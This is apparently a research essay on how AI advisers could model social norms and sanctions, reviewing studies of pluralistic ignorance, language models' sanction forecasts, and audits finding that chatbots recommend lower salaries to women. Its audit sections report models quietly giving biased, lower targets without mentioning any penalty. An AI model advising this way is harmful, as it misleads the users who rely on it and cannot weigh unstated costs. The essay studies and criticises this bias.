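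Shah and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer knows what people want. They simulated two kinds of traveller on a grid, one who likes grass and one who likes rocks. Neither could cross water. Given 20 unlabelled routes, their method sorted them by preference and looked for places whose removal from the map would make everyone's routes more likely. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no traveller had visited. They warn that if the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the method marks a square as impassable when people merely dislike it.

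At a firm where no woman has ever asked for a raise, this kind of method could infer that asking is impossible. It cannot represent an act that is possible but penalized, because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it infers only absolute prohibitions. Most social norms are like their example of a speed limit, which drivers generally obey but occasionally break.

People who watch others seem to allow for social costs. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied how people work backwards from what a pair of people did to what they wanted. In their model an act costs physical effort plus social discomfort, and

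discomfort = risk × (1 − *I*)^γ

Here *risk* is how far the act exposes the two people to each other, *I* is the intimacy of their relationship on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. For example, biting from the same burrito causes a couple almost no discomfort, but it is awkward for two colleagues.

Six experiments with 1,554 people tested the model. Participants took a couple's declining to share food as stronger evidence that they didn't want the food than the same choice by two people in a formal relationship. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments about food at 0.991. A version of the model that left out social discomfort made almost the same prediction whatever the relationship. The experiments measured what onlookers infer, not whether they are right, but the reasoning is sound. Where women face social sanctions for asking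 for money, a woman's silence is weak evidence that she doesn't want it.

However, the discomfort term doesn't separate fear from an internalised norm. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether discomfort comes from worries about contamination, threat or reputation. An adviser would need to model these sources separately, because concern for reputation should disappear when nobody will find out, while disgust at a stranger's saliva should not.

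### Data that help

It is useful to compare what people choose in private with what they choose in front of others. Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais (2017) did this in *'Acting Wife'* with students entering an elite American MBA programme. The students filled in a questionnaire about the jobs they wanted, which the careers office would use to place them in internships. Some, chosen at random, expected their classmates to see their answers. Single women who expected this asked for 18,000 dollars a year less, and said they would travel seven fewer days a month, than single women who thought their classmates would not see their answers. The latter group answered much like women with partners.

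The audience changed the single women's answers. If they had simply wanted lower pay, or had internalised a rule against ambition, they should have given the lower figure in private too. They probably feared a romantic sanction, since in a related experiment they avoided career-focused jobs most when single men would see their choices. In the firm, by contrast, the penalty comes from managers and colleagues. The private answers were hidden only from classmates, as the careers office still read them. Besides threatening people, an audience might also remind them of a rule they accept.

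Behavior can also be compared before and after a change in enforcement. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected United Nations diplomats in Manhattan from parking fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up significantly more unpaid violations. Fear of the New York authorities cannot explain that difference, because none of the diplomats had much to fear. In 2002 the city gained the power to confiscate violators' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply. Fisman and Miguel conclude that norms and enforcement both matter.

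The diplomats' situation is close to a natural test of behaviour without sanctions, but an ambassador could still reprimand someone who embarrassed the mission, and some missions may have cared more about this than others. So some of what looks like an internalised norm could be fear of a boss. The comparison is also between groups of diplomats, so we can't tell from it why any one of them paid.

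An adviser can usually ask the person directly, which wasn't possible in the parking study. The zero-sanction test for the woman is the question "If you knew that nobody would hold it against you, would you ask for the raise?" She might say that of course she would, that she would still feel grasping, or that she doesn't much want the money. Her answer may not be reliable, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. But people can often say that they are holding back because of how others would see them. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, almost three-quarters of the single women said they had avoided activities that would help their careers because they didn't want to appear ambitious.

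The distinction between fear and conviction may be too simple. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly accepts that there is a powerful case for a psychological system dedicated to norms, but argues that nobody has yet made a convincing case that this system has its own kind of motivation. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, think that different psychological mechanisms lie behind different norms and different people's compliance. If they are right, no single encoding will fit everybody at the firm. An adviser still needs to know whether her reluctance would go away if the threat did, but it doesn't need to settle the psychology.

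### Whose valuation counts

The severity of a sanction is how bad it is for the person who bears it. Being left out of lunch might be a relief to one woman and make another miserable, and an adviser who finds office lunches tedious should not treat the second woman's loss as zero. In the pay example, with a 0.3 chance of a penalty, the break-even severity is 10,000 dollars. A woman should ask if she would mind the penalty less than losing that amount, and keep quiet if she would mind it more. An adviser could therefore properly give two women different advice even though they work for the same people.

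Probabilities are different, because she can be mistaken about them. If she thinks a penalty is nearly certain and the evidence suggests a probability of 0.3, the adviser should tell her so. The 16-year-old who wants to come out to her brother could make the opposite mistake by assuming he would never really hurt her. An adviser that takes her safety seriously shouldn't simply adopt her estimate.

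A system that also corrects the woman's valuation of disapproval is dangerous, even if the correction might help her. She may mind disapproval so much only because she grew up being punished for assertiveness, and she might be better off if she minded less. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent trying to maximise what it believes a person wants will gain by overriding her choices if it regards her as irrational. An adviser can ask whether the penalty would really be that bad, or whether it would still matter to her in a year. If she says that it would, her figure should stand.

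Sometimes the user accepts the norm. She may agree that pressing for money is vulgar, for a man as much as for a woman, and feel that by doing it she would lose self-respect she values at 1,000 dollars. The value of asking is then −400 for her, and advising her to keep quiet is reasonable. This is the same number as with the norm penalty, but the deduction now reflects what she wants and was not added by the system. If she changes her mind about the norm, this deduction should disappear, whereas the norm penalty would remain.

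Her acceptance of the rule might rest on pluralistic ignorance, in which most of her colleagues privately reject the rule but think the others accept it. If so, the adviser should tell her before treating her commitment as settled. Her commitment also covers only her own conduct. The girl's brother may sincerely accept a norm against lesbians, but that gives an adviser no reason to help him impose it on his sister.

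### Keeping costly options on the list

A planner that deletes an option also hides the reason for deleting it. The woman never learns that asking was only slightly worse than silence, or that it would become the better choice if one hostile manager left. If the planner instead keeps the option and gives it a large penalty, she can still compare it with silence, and the penalty can be revised when her situation changes.

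Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a case that shows how badly deletion can go wrong. The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long and use only dark feathers. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. They treat the mockery as evidence that the arrow customs are rules and not just habits, and argue that an AI system that broke them while making arrows would be out of line with the Awá's moral code. That seems right for a machine working for the whole group, but the man himself might want help with his arrows. A planner with dark feathers as a hard constraint could not represent the arrows he already makes, let alone show him what sanctions he faces for making them.

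The case for a constraint is stronger when the sanction is lethal. The girl's brother has talked of killing lesbians. Multiplying a guess about the probability that he would kill her by a guess about the value of her life would be a poor way to decide whether she should tell him, because any error in the probability matters too much. An adviser could reasonably refuse to recommend any plan that carries a serious risk of her being killed. That rule constrains an outcome, her death, whereas treating the norm as a hard constraint would forbid her from coming out. Under the adviser's rule, she could still tell a friend at school today, and tell her brother years later if the danger had passed.

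Planners should also search for ways to reach the same goal at a lower social cost. Chen and colleagues include such options in their stories. Two coworkers who want the same burrito can fetch a knife and divide it, which takes more effort but spares them the awkwardness of biting from the same end. At the firm, the woman might wait until after the promotion round to ask. Suppose waiting costs her 500 dollars in delayed pay and lowers the chance of a penalty from 0.3 to 0.1. Asking later is then worth 3,000 − 800 − 500 = +1,700, compared with +600 for asking now. She might also get an outside offer first, or ask with several colleagues. A planner that had deleted "asking for a raise" could not find any of these alternatives.

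A language model could help with the search. In Chen and colleagues' system, one language-model component proposes alternative actions the pair could have taken. Another scores each action for how well it satisfies their desires, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A separate probabilistic model does the reasoning. They built the system to explain how people interpret behaviour, but an adviser could search for options in the same way and show the user the predicted sanctions so they can challenge them. The scores would need checking, since a model trained on prejudiced writing might rate an assertive request as riskier than it is.

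Some options reduce a sanction by partly complying with the norm. The woman might be safer if she apologised for asking, smiled a lot and said that asking was her husband's idea. That could be the best choice for her, and an adviser should be willing to mention it, although it might help the rule persist if many women did the same. But the adviser should count the indignity as a drawback if she feels it, and list this option beside the plain request with the likely drawbacks of each.

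## How well people and language models predict sanctions

An adviser who thinks a norm is unfair can still reinforce it by overestimating the penalty for breaking it. In the pay example, if the adviser thinks the chance of a penalty is above the break-even point when it is really below, the adviser will tell the woman to keep quiet, just as someone who believed in the norm would.

Random errors would do less damage than estimates that are always too high, because they would lead some women to ask and others to stay silent. Estimates that are always too high only discourage asking, and few people ever find out that they were wrong. A woman who asks because her adviser was too optimistic soon learns how her colleagues react, but if she stays silent because the adviser was too pessimistic, she sees no backlash and the advice seems to have worked.

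This doesn't justify biasing the estimate downward. The girl whose brother has talked of killing lesbians could be killed if her adviser's estimate is too low. Both need an accurate forecast, and people are often bad at making one.

### What Saudi men believed about their neighbours

Pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but think that others accept it, can be self-sustaining. People who think their opinion is stigmatized hide it for fear of sanctions, and if most of them do this, each one sees a community that seems to disagree.

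Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, ran a study in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives did. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29 in his session. The men answered anonymously on their phones, seated so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. One question was whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others had said yes, and the closest guess won a 20-dollar gift card.

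Among the men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that 63% did. Nearly three-quarters underestimated the share in their own session.

The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, a chart of how their session had answered. Every man then chose between a 5-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who saw no chart, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who saw it. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate was 21.4% without the chart and 33.5% with it. The rate hardly differed among men who had overestimated support, although the difference between these two groups' responses to the chart was not statistically significant.

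Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them. In the group that had seen the chart, 16.2% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% in the other group. In the chart group, 5.8% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1.1%. The groups differed less in how many men said their wives worked outside the home, at 9.4% and 7.4%, and that difference could easily be chance.

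In a further experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls, which paid 20% more. It told a random subset of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%.

The men might have overstated their support to please the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of three ordinary statements about the labour market, and others the same list plus the statement about women. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages implied that 80% supported women working, close to the 82% who said so when asked directly.

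The study measured beliefs about approval, and the researchers inferred from the men's behaviour that they now expected less stigma. But people can face sanctions even when most others approve. If 87% of the men in a room of 30 approve, about four disapprove, and those four can still gossip a lot. Still, someone who greatly overestimates how many neighbours disapprove will probably overestimate the gossip too.

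People's errors can also differ between closely related norms. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. An adviser therefore can't assume that every restrictive norm has less support than people think.

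People seem to misjudge others' views partly because they don't discuss them. In another national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. The cause could run either way, since a man who expects disapproval may avoid the subject. An adviser could still ask the woman at the firm whether any colleague has told her what he thinks about women asking for money, or whether she is guessing.

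### From disapproval to penalties

Someone can correctly believe that certain people disapprove of an act and still not know what those people will do. Data on real sanctions are rare, but *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) provides some. For two weeks, 257 people in the Netherlands reported acts that they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper, and said how they had responded. They told someone else about the act in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%.

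People with less power than the offender gossiped and avoided more, and confronted less. The more wrong they thought an act was, the less likely they were to confront the person who did it. So a woman who has heard no complaints can't safely conclude that nobody minds. But these percentages don't predict how people will react to her, because they cover only acts that somebody noticed and thought wrong. They would leave out a colleague who heard her ask for more money and saw nothing wrong with it.

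Language models are very good at predicting disapproval, which is one part of predicting sanctions. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations (for example, laughing at a job interview or reading in church) and had 555 Americans rate how appropriate some of the pairings were. They then asked models to predict the average ratings. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were, and three later models each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

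The comparison slightly favors the models, because they were predicting the average rating while people were giving their own. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the actual average was 7.72.

### NormReact

The study by Rai and colleagues, cited earlier for its findings about human raters, mainly tested language models. Its benchmark, NormReact, takes norm violations from an existing collection of social situations and presents each in two versions, one with a man and one with a woman. The American raters each judged three scenarios. For both the "would" and the "should" question, they chose from eight responses that ranged from physical confrontation and telling the authorities to doing nothing and celebrating.

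Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were their developers' newest closed models at the time. The other three were smaller *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

The raters expected considerable restraint, especially from strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation. The largest error was in the open-weight models, which overpredicted gossip among weak ties, such as coworkers, by as much as 66%. The closed models and one open-weight model did predict inaction more often for strangers.

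The models' errors got worse when the question changed from "would" to "should". People still preferred restraint, while the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation. This may show only that the models favor harsher enforcement than people do against actual wrongdoing, since raters judged 73% of the situations morally wrong. Rai and colleagues give the example of a coworker who takes credit for someone else's work. A model that recommends confronting that coworker may still strongly advise against confronting a woman for asking for a raise.

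The models also mispredicted feelings. Open-weight models predicted too much anger and disgust from observers, and closed models predicted too much contempt from weak ties and strangers. All of them predicted much less shame and guilt than people expected the offender's family and friends to feel. Rai and colleagues point out that such feelings can lead relatives to mediate or make amends. A forecast for the girl that left out shame and guilt could overlook a relative who might calm her brother down.

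Rai and colleagues also reduced the behavioural task to a yes-or-no question about whether an observer would impose any sanction. They scored the models with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted sanctions that raters also expected) with *recall* (the share of expected sanctions that the model predicted) and has a maximum of 1. For "would" questions, they report averages of 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers, although elsewhere in the paper they give 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for weak ties. Scores for "should" questions were lower, at 0.62 for close ties and 0.46 for weak ties.

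Some of the drop for strangers may come from the F1 measure itself rather than from a poorer understanding of strangers. A program that always predicted a sanction would get an F1 of 0.89 if raters expected one in 80% of cases, but only 0.57 if they expected one in 40%.

F1 also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed sanctions, which is what matters most to the person asking. In one task about strangers, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had 0.69 and 0.96. Their F1 scores were similar, at about 0.76 and 0.80. But Llama raised more false alarms, and that kind of error would keep the woman quiet when she could safely ask. Claude missed more of the reactions that raters expected, which would expose the girl to danger.

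The benchmark records what raters expect, and nobody observed what happened to the people in the scenarios. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may themselves overestimate punishment, as people often do. If so, the models exaggerate an estimate that was already too high. Raters may instead underestimate gossip, since its targets often never hear about it. Checking for either error would require records of real sanctions.

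A model could also do well on NormReact and still overestimate or underestimate the penalty facing the woman at the firm, whose colleagues penalise women for something they accept in men. The raters' answers showed no robust difference between male and female offenders. Rai and colleagues suspect that swapping the names may have been too weak a cue to bring out gendered expectations.

Rai and colleagues worry that chatbots could create a new kind of pluralistic ignorance, in which many users believe that their communities are more punitive than they are. In Riyadh, men had to guess their neighbours' views because they seldom discussed them. A chatbot would answer confidently, and a user who trusted it would have even less reason to ask the neighbours.

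### Base models and models trained on human preferences

The harshness could come from pre-training, if writers on the internet describe outrage more often than indifference. It could also come from further training, if raters reward answers that condemn wrongdoing firmly. Rai and colleagues suggest both explanations but couldn't separate them, because they tested only models that had been through further training.

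*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares models before and after that training, though on a different task. It used 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version from the same developer with further training, which the paper calls *aligned*. The task was to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a buyer repeatedly decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, even of bad goods. The games also included price negotiations and repeated versions of two classic games about cooperation and coordination.

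At each decision, the researchers gave the model the history of the game and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". For each pair of base and aligned models, they checked whose probabilities correlated better with what people did. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22, excluding those in which neither model was informative. Base models stayed well ahead when both models received identical prompts, and when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do.

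The result reversed when there was no history. Aligned models predicted better than base models in games that people played only once, by 57 to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Within the longer games, aligned models also predicted the first round of bargaining better, by 61 to 32, but base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences pulls a model's predictions towards conduct that people approve of. People bluff, hold grudges and retaliate, and raters don't usually reward a model for doing so. In a single simple game, people have less opportunity to do these things, and their choices stay closer to the textbook solution. The aligned models didn't do worse in such games, so they evidently hadn't just become worse at everything.

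This is some evidence that a base model would forecast sanctions better than a chatbot, because turning down a stingy offer can be a way of punishing whoever made it. But a player may also turn down an offer in the hope of a better one, and none of the games recorded gossip or exclusion. The people were also playing against language models, although none of them knew this for certain. The 120 pairs were all open-weight, so the result may not carry over to the closed models that most people consult.

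The study also does not show whether a chatbot would predict too much sanctioning or too little. In NormReact, aligned models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, although they might be expected to predict too little retaliation if their further training favours approved conduct. Raters may prefer models that are forgiving when bargaining and stern when discussing wrongdoing, but this is speculation. Running NormReact on base and aligned versions of the same models would directly test how the further training affects their predictions.

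The woman's colleagues have years of history with her and with each other, as players do in the later rounds of a game. But her message to a chatbot may contain almost none of that history, so the chatbot's task is more like predicting a first round.

Another way to forecast sanctions would be to simulate the firm, with language models playing the colleagues, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared four models with people in games where a player could pay to punish an unfair division. All four punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, and the cost generally deterred them less. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of simulated players could pay to punish members who contributed too little to a common fund. The option to punish raises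 contributions in human groups, but it lowered them for four of the nine models. A model that punishes freely in a game might still predict accurately that people won't. But a simulation depends on how the models themselves act, so simulated colleagues could easily be harsher than real ones.

### The Feeling Rules benchmark

A model that predicts a harsh sanction can seem to share the disapproval behind it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Feeling Rules in Language Models* that a chatbot may call a user's anger appropriate when asked openly, while a less direct measure shows that it treats the anger as inappropriate. They call this an "endorsement–exposure gap" and see it as evidence of hidden norms. If they are right, a model's statements about a norm would not be enough to show whether it approves of the norm.

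The benchmark has 1,320 short scenes set in places such as courts, hospitals, welfare offices and workplaces. Each scene puts the reader in a role, describes an event and names a feeling. The feeling ranges from slight to extreme, and the person has it either in private or in public. A scene might describe an employee who feels very angry after someone treats her dismissively.

The explicit probe asks the model to label the feeling appropriate, inappropriate or dependent on circumstances. The implicit probe gives it a sentence to complete, "most people in that setting would consider this feeling to be", and compares the probability of "acceptable" with that of "unacceptable". If the model gives these words probabilities *a* and *u*, its implicit disapproval is *u* / (*a* + *u*). The averages for the four models that took both tests were:

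| Model | Share labelled inappropriate (explicit) | Average disapproval (implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.592 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.621 | 0.548 |
| Qwen3 | 0.312 | 0.434 |
| DeepSeek | 0.349 | 0.698 |

DeepSeek's explicit and implicit answers differ, but both are forecasts of other people's opinions. The explicit probe's instructions are to infer typical social judgements and "not your personal ideals", and the implicit sentence is about what most people in the setting would think. DeepSeek's forecasts change depending on how one asks, which is a good reason to distrust them. The gap doesn't show that DeepSeek approves of the judgements it predicts or is hiding its own severity.

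Some of the gap could arise because the explicit probe allows the answer "depends", while the implicit probe forces a choice. This can't explain all of DeepSeek's gap of about 35 percentage points, because no model answered "depends" in more than 18.6% of cases. The pattern also held when Fan and colleagues used the words "appropriate" and "inappropriate" in the implicit probe. The rest of the gap could arise because the explicit probe elicits a considered label and the implicit probe elicits the most likely next word.

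A strict answer may also be correct. Five graduate students labelled 480 of the scenes by what most people in the role would find acceptable. On strong feelings in public, the stricter models, Claude and Llama, matched the students' majority label more than 74% of the time, and the more permissive models did worse. The students were a small, unrepresentative group who agreed only moderately with one another. But if they were right, the permissive models underestimated disapproval, and someone who relied on them before losing her temper at work could face more of it than she expected.

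### Separating a forecast from approval

To find out whether a model approves of a norm, a tester has to ask it something other than what people think. For the woman at the firm, the tester could ask how likely her colleagues are to penalise her, whether most of them think women ought not to ask, and whether penalising her would be fair. The answers should all take the same form, such as a number from 0 to 100, so that format alone can't explain a gap between them. A model that answers the fairness question well may only have learned what raters like to hear, but its answers would still be more informative about approval than another forecast.

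The tester also needs records of what happened to people who broke the norm, including those who went unpunished. A diary study like that of Molho and colleagues could follow the women who ask for raises instead of the people who might punish them. Some penalties would take years to appear, and others might stay hidden from the women, so the records would have to include promotions and colleagues' accounts.

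The choice of norms matters as well. If a test uses only rules that are both fair and strictly enforced, a model that approves of them and a model that merely predicts their enforcement will give similar answers. The test should include unfair rules that people enforce harshly and fair rules that hardly anyone enforces. It could then fit the model's forecasts to a simple equation:

forecast = actual rate + *b* + *cA*

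Here *A* is 1 if the model judges the norm fair and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is how much the model generally overestimates punishment, and *c* is the extra amount it predicts when it judges the norm fair. Suppose the actual rate is 0.3 for two norms, one that the model judges fair and one that it judges unfair. A model that forecasts 0.45 for both has a *b* of 0.15 and a *c* of zero, so it overestimates punishment by the same amount whether or not it judges the norm fair. If it forecasts 0.45 for the fair norm and 0.3 for the unfair one, *c* is 0.15, and its judgment of the norm may be affecting its forecast.

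*c* could also be negative. A model that rates a rule as backward may overestimate how cruel the rule's supporters are, and so how much they will punish people who break it. Its predictions would then frighten people into obeying the rule.

Finally, the tester should ask for the forecast and the advice together, because the salary figures alone can't show why a chatbot recommends a lower request to a woman than to a man. It may predict a larger penalty for her, or it may apply the rule for its own sake.

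## How AI systems advise people who face restrictive norms

A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't see what answer a man with the same career would get, but researchers can compare the answers by sending a model the same question thousands of times and changing only the user's gender.

### The salary audits

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two studies totalling 86,000 separate queries. The first study used 6,000 open-ended questions modelled on what mid-level and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach. Each imaginary user stated their gender, was 35 or 45, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. Men received higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and job, by an average of $2,408.

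For the second study, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. This time only a first name and the matching pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The gap was 1,594 dollars for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 15,915 dollars for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average across the four was 5,820 dollars, so the gaps for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 2,900 dollars. Because Claude accounts for most of the overall average, Born and colleagues advise readers to rely on the direction of the gap and the separate figures for each model. More advanced models have since replaced these four, and the size of the gap may well have changed.

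The models also gave men more room to negotiate. Claude's recommended salary range, from the lowest acceptable to the highest, spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. GPT's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women.

In the first study, the advice on what to negotiate besides salary covered standard items such as health and retirement benefits about equally for both sexes. Other items differed: 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women, while advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% of the mentions of severance pay and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

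The second study had the models rank a fixed list of 25 terms from most to least important. The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men, with no significant difference for wellness programmes. The odds that a model would rank remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The same odds ratio was 2.26 for parental leave, 0.75 for a salary increase and 0.61 for stock options.

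Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term with caregiving, the less importance the models tended to give it for men compared with women. The correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. All four models showed this pattern.

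The models gave the women a different agenda even though none of these imaginary users had mentioned children. Each recommendation could be sensible on its own, since many women do want parental leave, but an issue that a candidate never raises is unlikely to end up in the contract. Born and colleagues measured only the advice and don't know how many real users would follow it.

Older models had a similar bias. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models what opening salary to request for jobs in Denver. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. They also tended to suggest higher salaries to people who called themselves expatriates than to those who called themselves refugees.

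### Three explanations for the gap

A model might recommend lower negotiating targets to women than to men because it predicts that employers will punish women who ask for a lot. The lower target could then be a way to protect them, and the norm would affect the advice only through the predicted cost of the sanction.

The model might instead be guessing what women want. Perhaps women on average care more about flexible hours and less about pay than men do, and the model assumes that each woman shares those priorities. Born and colleagues argue that this would still be statistical discrimination, because the user has said nothing about her own preferences. They also cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together once people saw what those terms would cost them in the long run.

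Or the model may be copying patterns in its training text. Women earn less on average, so text about women's salaries will tend to give lower figures, and articles for working mothers discuss childcare more than stock options. A model could reproduce these associations without representing an employer's reaction or a user's wishes.

The audit doesn't establish which of these explanations are true, though some results fit one better than another. Fear of backlash could explain the lower salary targets but hardly explains why severance pay should matter more to men. The correlation with breadwinner and caregiver roles fits both guessed preferences and copying. More than one explanation could be true, and their relative importance could differ between models, which might be why Claude's gap was ten times Llama's.

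### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could separate the explanations by adding facts to the audit's prompts, in the same words for men and women. One addition would provide a zero-sanction test for salary advice by removing the threat of backlash. Researchers would specify that an outside agency negotiates for every candidate and identifies them only by number, so nobody at the firm learns who asked for what. A second addition would remove the need to guess preferences by having the candidate say that pay matters most and that they have no caring responsibilities. Each prompt would contain neither addition, one of them, or both.

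| Added to the prompt | If the model predicts backlash | If it guesses preferences | If it copies patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous negotiation | Gap closes | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Stated priorities | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Both | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap stays |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 6,000 dollars with neither addition, 5,000 with anonymity, 3,000 with stated priorities and 2,000 with both. Predicted backlash would account for 1,000 dollars of the gap, guessed preferences for 3,000, and copying probably for the remaining 2,000. If the two separate reductions did not add up to the combined one, the explanations would be interacting, for instance because the model predicts worse backlash against women who say they care about money.

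As with any zero-sanction test, the researchers would have to check in a separate query that the model no longer predicts a penalty. If it still does, any remaining gap would not show that copying occurred.

Another prompt could test directly for copying by describing an invented country where women are the main earners and firms punish men who ask for more. A model that reasons from the description should advise men more cautiously. If it still gives men the higher number, it is probably repeating familiar associations.

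None of this would show where in training the bias arose. To find that out, Born and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training, or changing the training data and observing the effect.

### Whether real backlash would justify different advice

There is good experimental evidence that women can be penalised for negotiating. Bowles, who co-wrote the audit, had studied this almost twenty years earlier with Linda Babcock and Lei Lai in *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations* (2007). In the first two experiments, participants read about job candidates who had or had not tried to negotiate for more pay, and they penalised women more than men for negotiating. In a third experiment, participants watched candidates on video. Male participants penalised female candidates more than male candidates for negotiating,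 whereas female participants penalised candidates of both sexes. Resistance to the women who negotiated was associated with seeing them as less nice and more demanding.

A fourth experiment put participants in the candidate's place. Women were less inclined than men to negotiate with a male evaluator, and their nervousness explained the difference. Men and women did not differ in this respect when the evaluator was a woman. So the women's caution roughly matched the penalties in the third experiment, although women who expected a female evaluator to be lenient would have been too optimistic.

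These were experiments with hypothetical hiring decisions, and participants had no working relationship with the candidates. Later research on real workplaces complicates the picture. *Do Women Ask?* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2018) used Australian survey data and found that women asked for raises about as often as comparable men but got them less often. *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024) found that among recent MBA graduates of an American business school, 54% of the women and 44% of the men said they had negotiated their job offers. Neither result shows how often women are punished for asking, since a refusal isn't itself a punishment. But both count against advising women on the assumption that women don't ask.

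The penalty also seems to depend on the situation. In a field experiment with nearly 2,500 job-seekers, Leibbrandt and List (2015) found that men were more likely than women to negotiate when an advertisement didn't state whether pay was negotiable, but that the difference disappeared when it stated that pay was negotiable. *The Dynamics of Gender and Alternatives in Negotiation* (Dannals et al., 2021) studied more than 2,500 people and found that women did worse than men only when they had a strong outside option. These women's negotiations also broke down unusually often, although they had not made more aggressive first offers. In the earlier pay example, an offer from another employer only made asking safer. These results suggest that such an offer could also make a hostile reaction more likely, so an adviser should count both effects.

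Even a well-established penalty for negotiating would not automatically justify a lower target. The 2007 experiments mainly compared candidates who negotiated with candidates who didn't, so they provide evidence about whether to ask rather than how much to ask for. A lower target helps only if it makes a penalty less likely or less severe. In the pay example, asking for 6,000 dollars was worth 600, after allowing for a possible penalty as bad as losing 8,000. If she asks for 4,000 instead and this raises the chance of success to 0.6, the expected gain before any penalty falls from 3,000 to 2,400 dollars. If the penalty would be just as severe, the smaller request is better only if it brings the chance of a penalty below (2,400 − 600) ÷ 8,000 = 0.225. If managers resent the asking itself, a lower target reduces her expected gain without reducing the penalty.

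A change of wording might protect her with less sacrifice. Bowles and Babcock (2013) tested ways for women to justify a request by referring to their working relationships, and found that some of these made evaluators more willing to pay and improved their opinion of the woman. She may find this irritating, and an adviser should let her decide whether to do it.

The evidence could therefore justify giving a woman a warning that a man doesn't need, such as "some managers hold this against women, so find out how yours reacted last time." She could check that warning or ignore it. The evidence doesn't seem to justify quietly recommending $15,915 less to her, because she can't weigh a penalty that nobody has mentioned.

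### Advice about coming out

An AI system that suggests a lower salary target may overstate the danger of breaking a norm. Early chatbots often made the opposite mistake with young queer people by encouraging them to be open about their identity before finding out who might hurt them.

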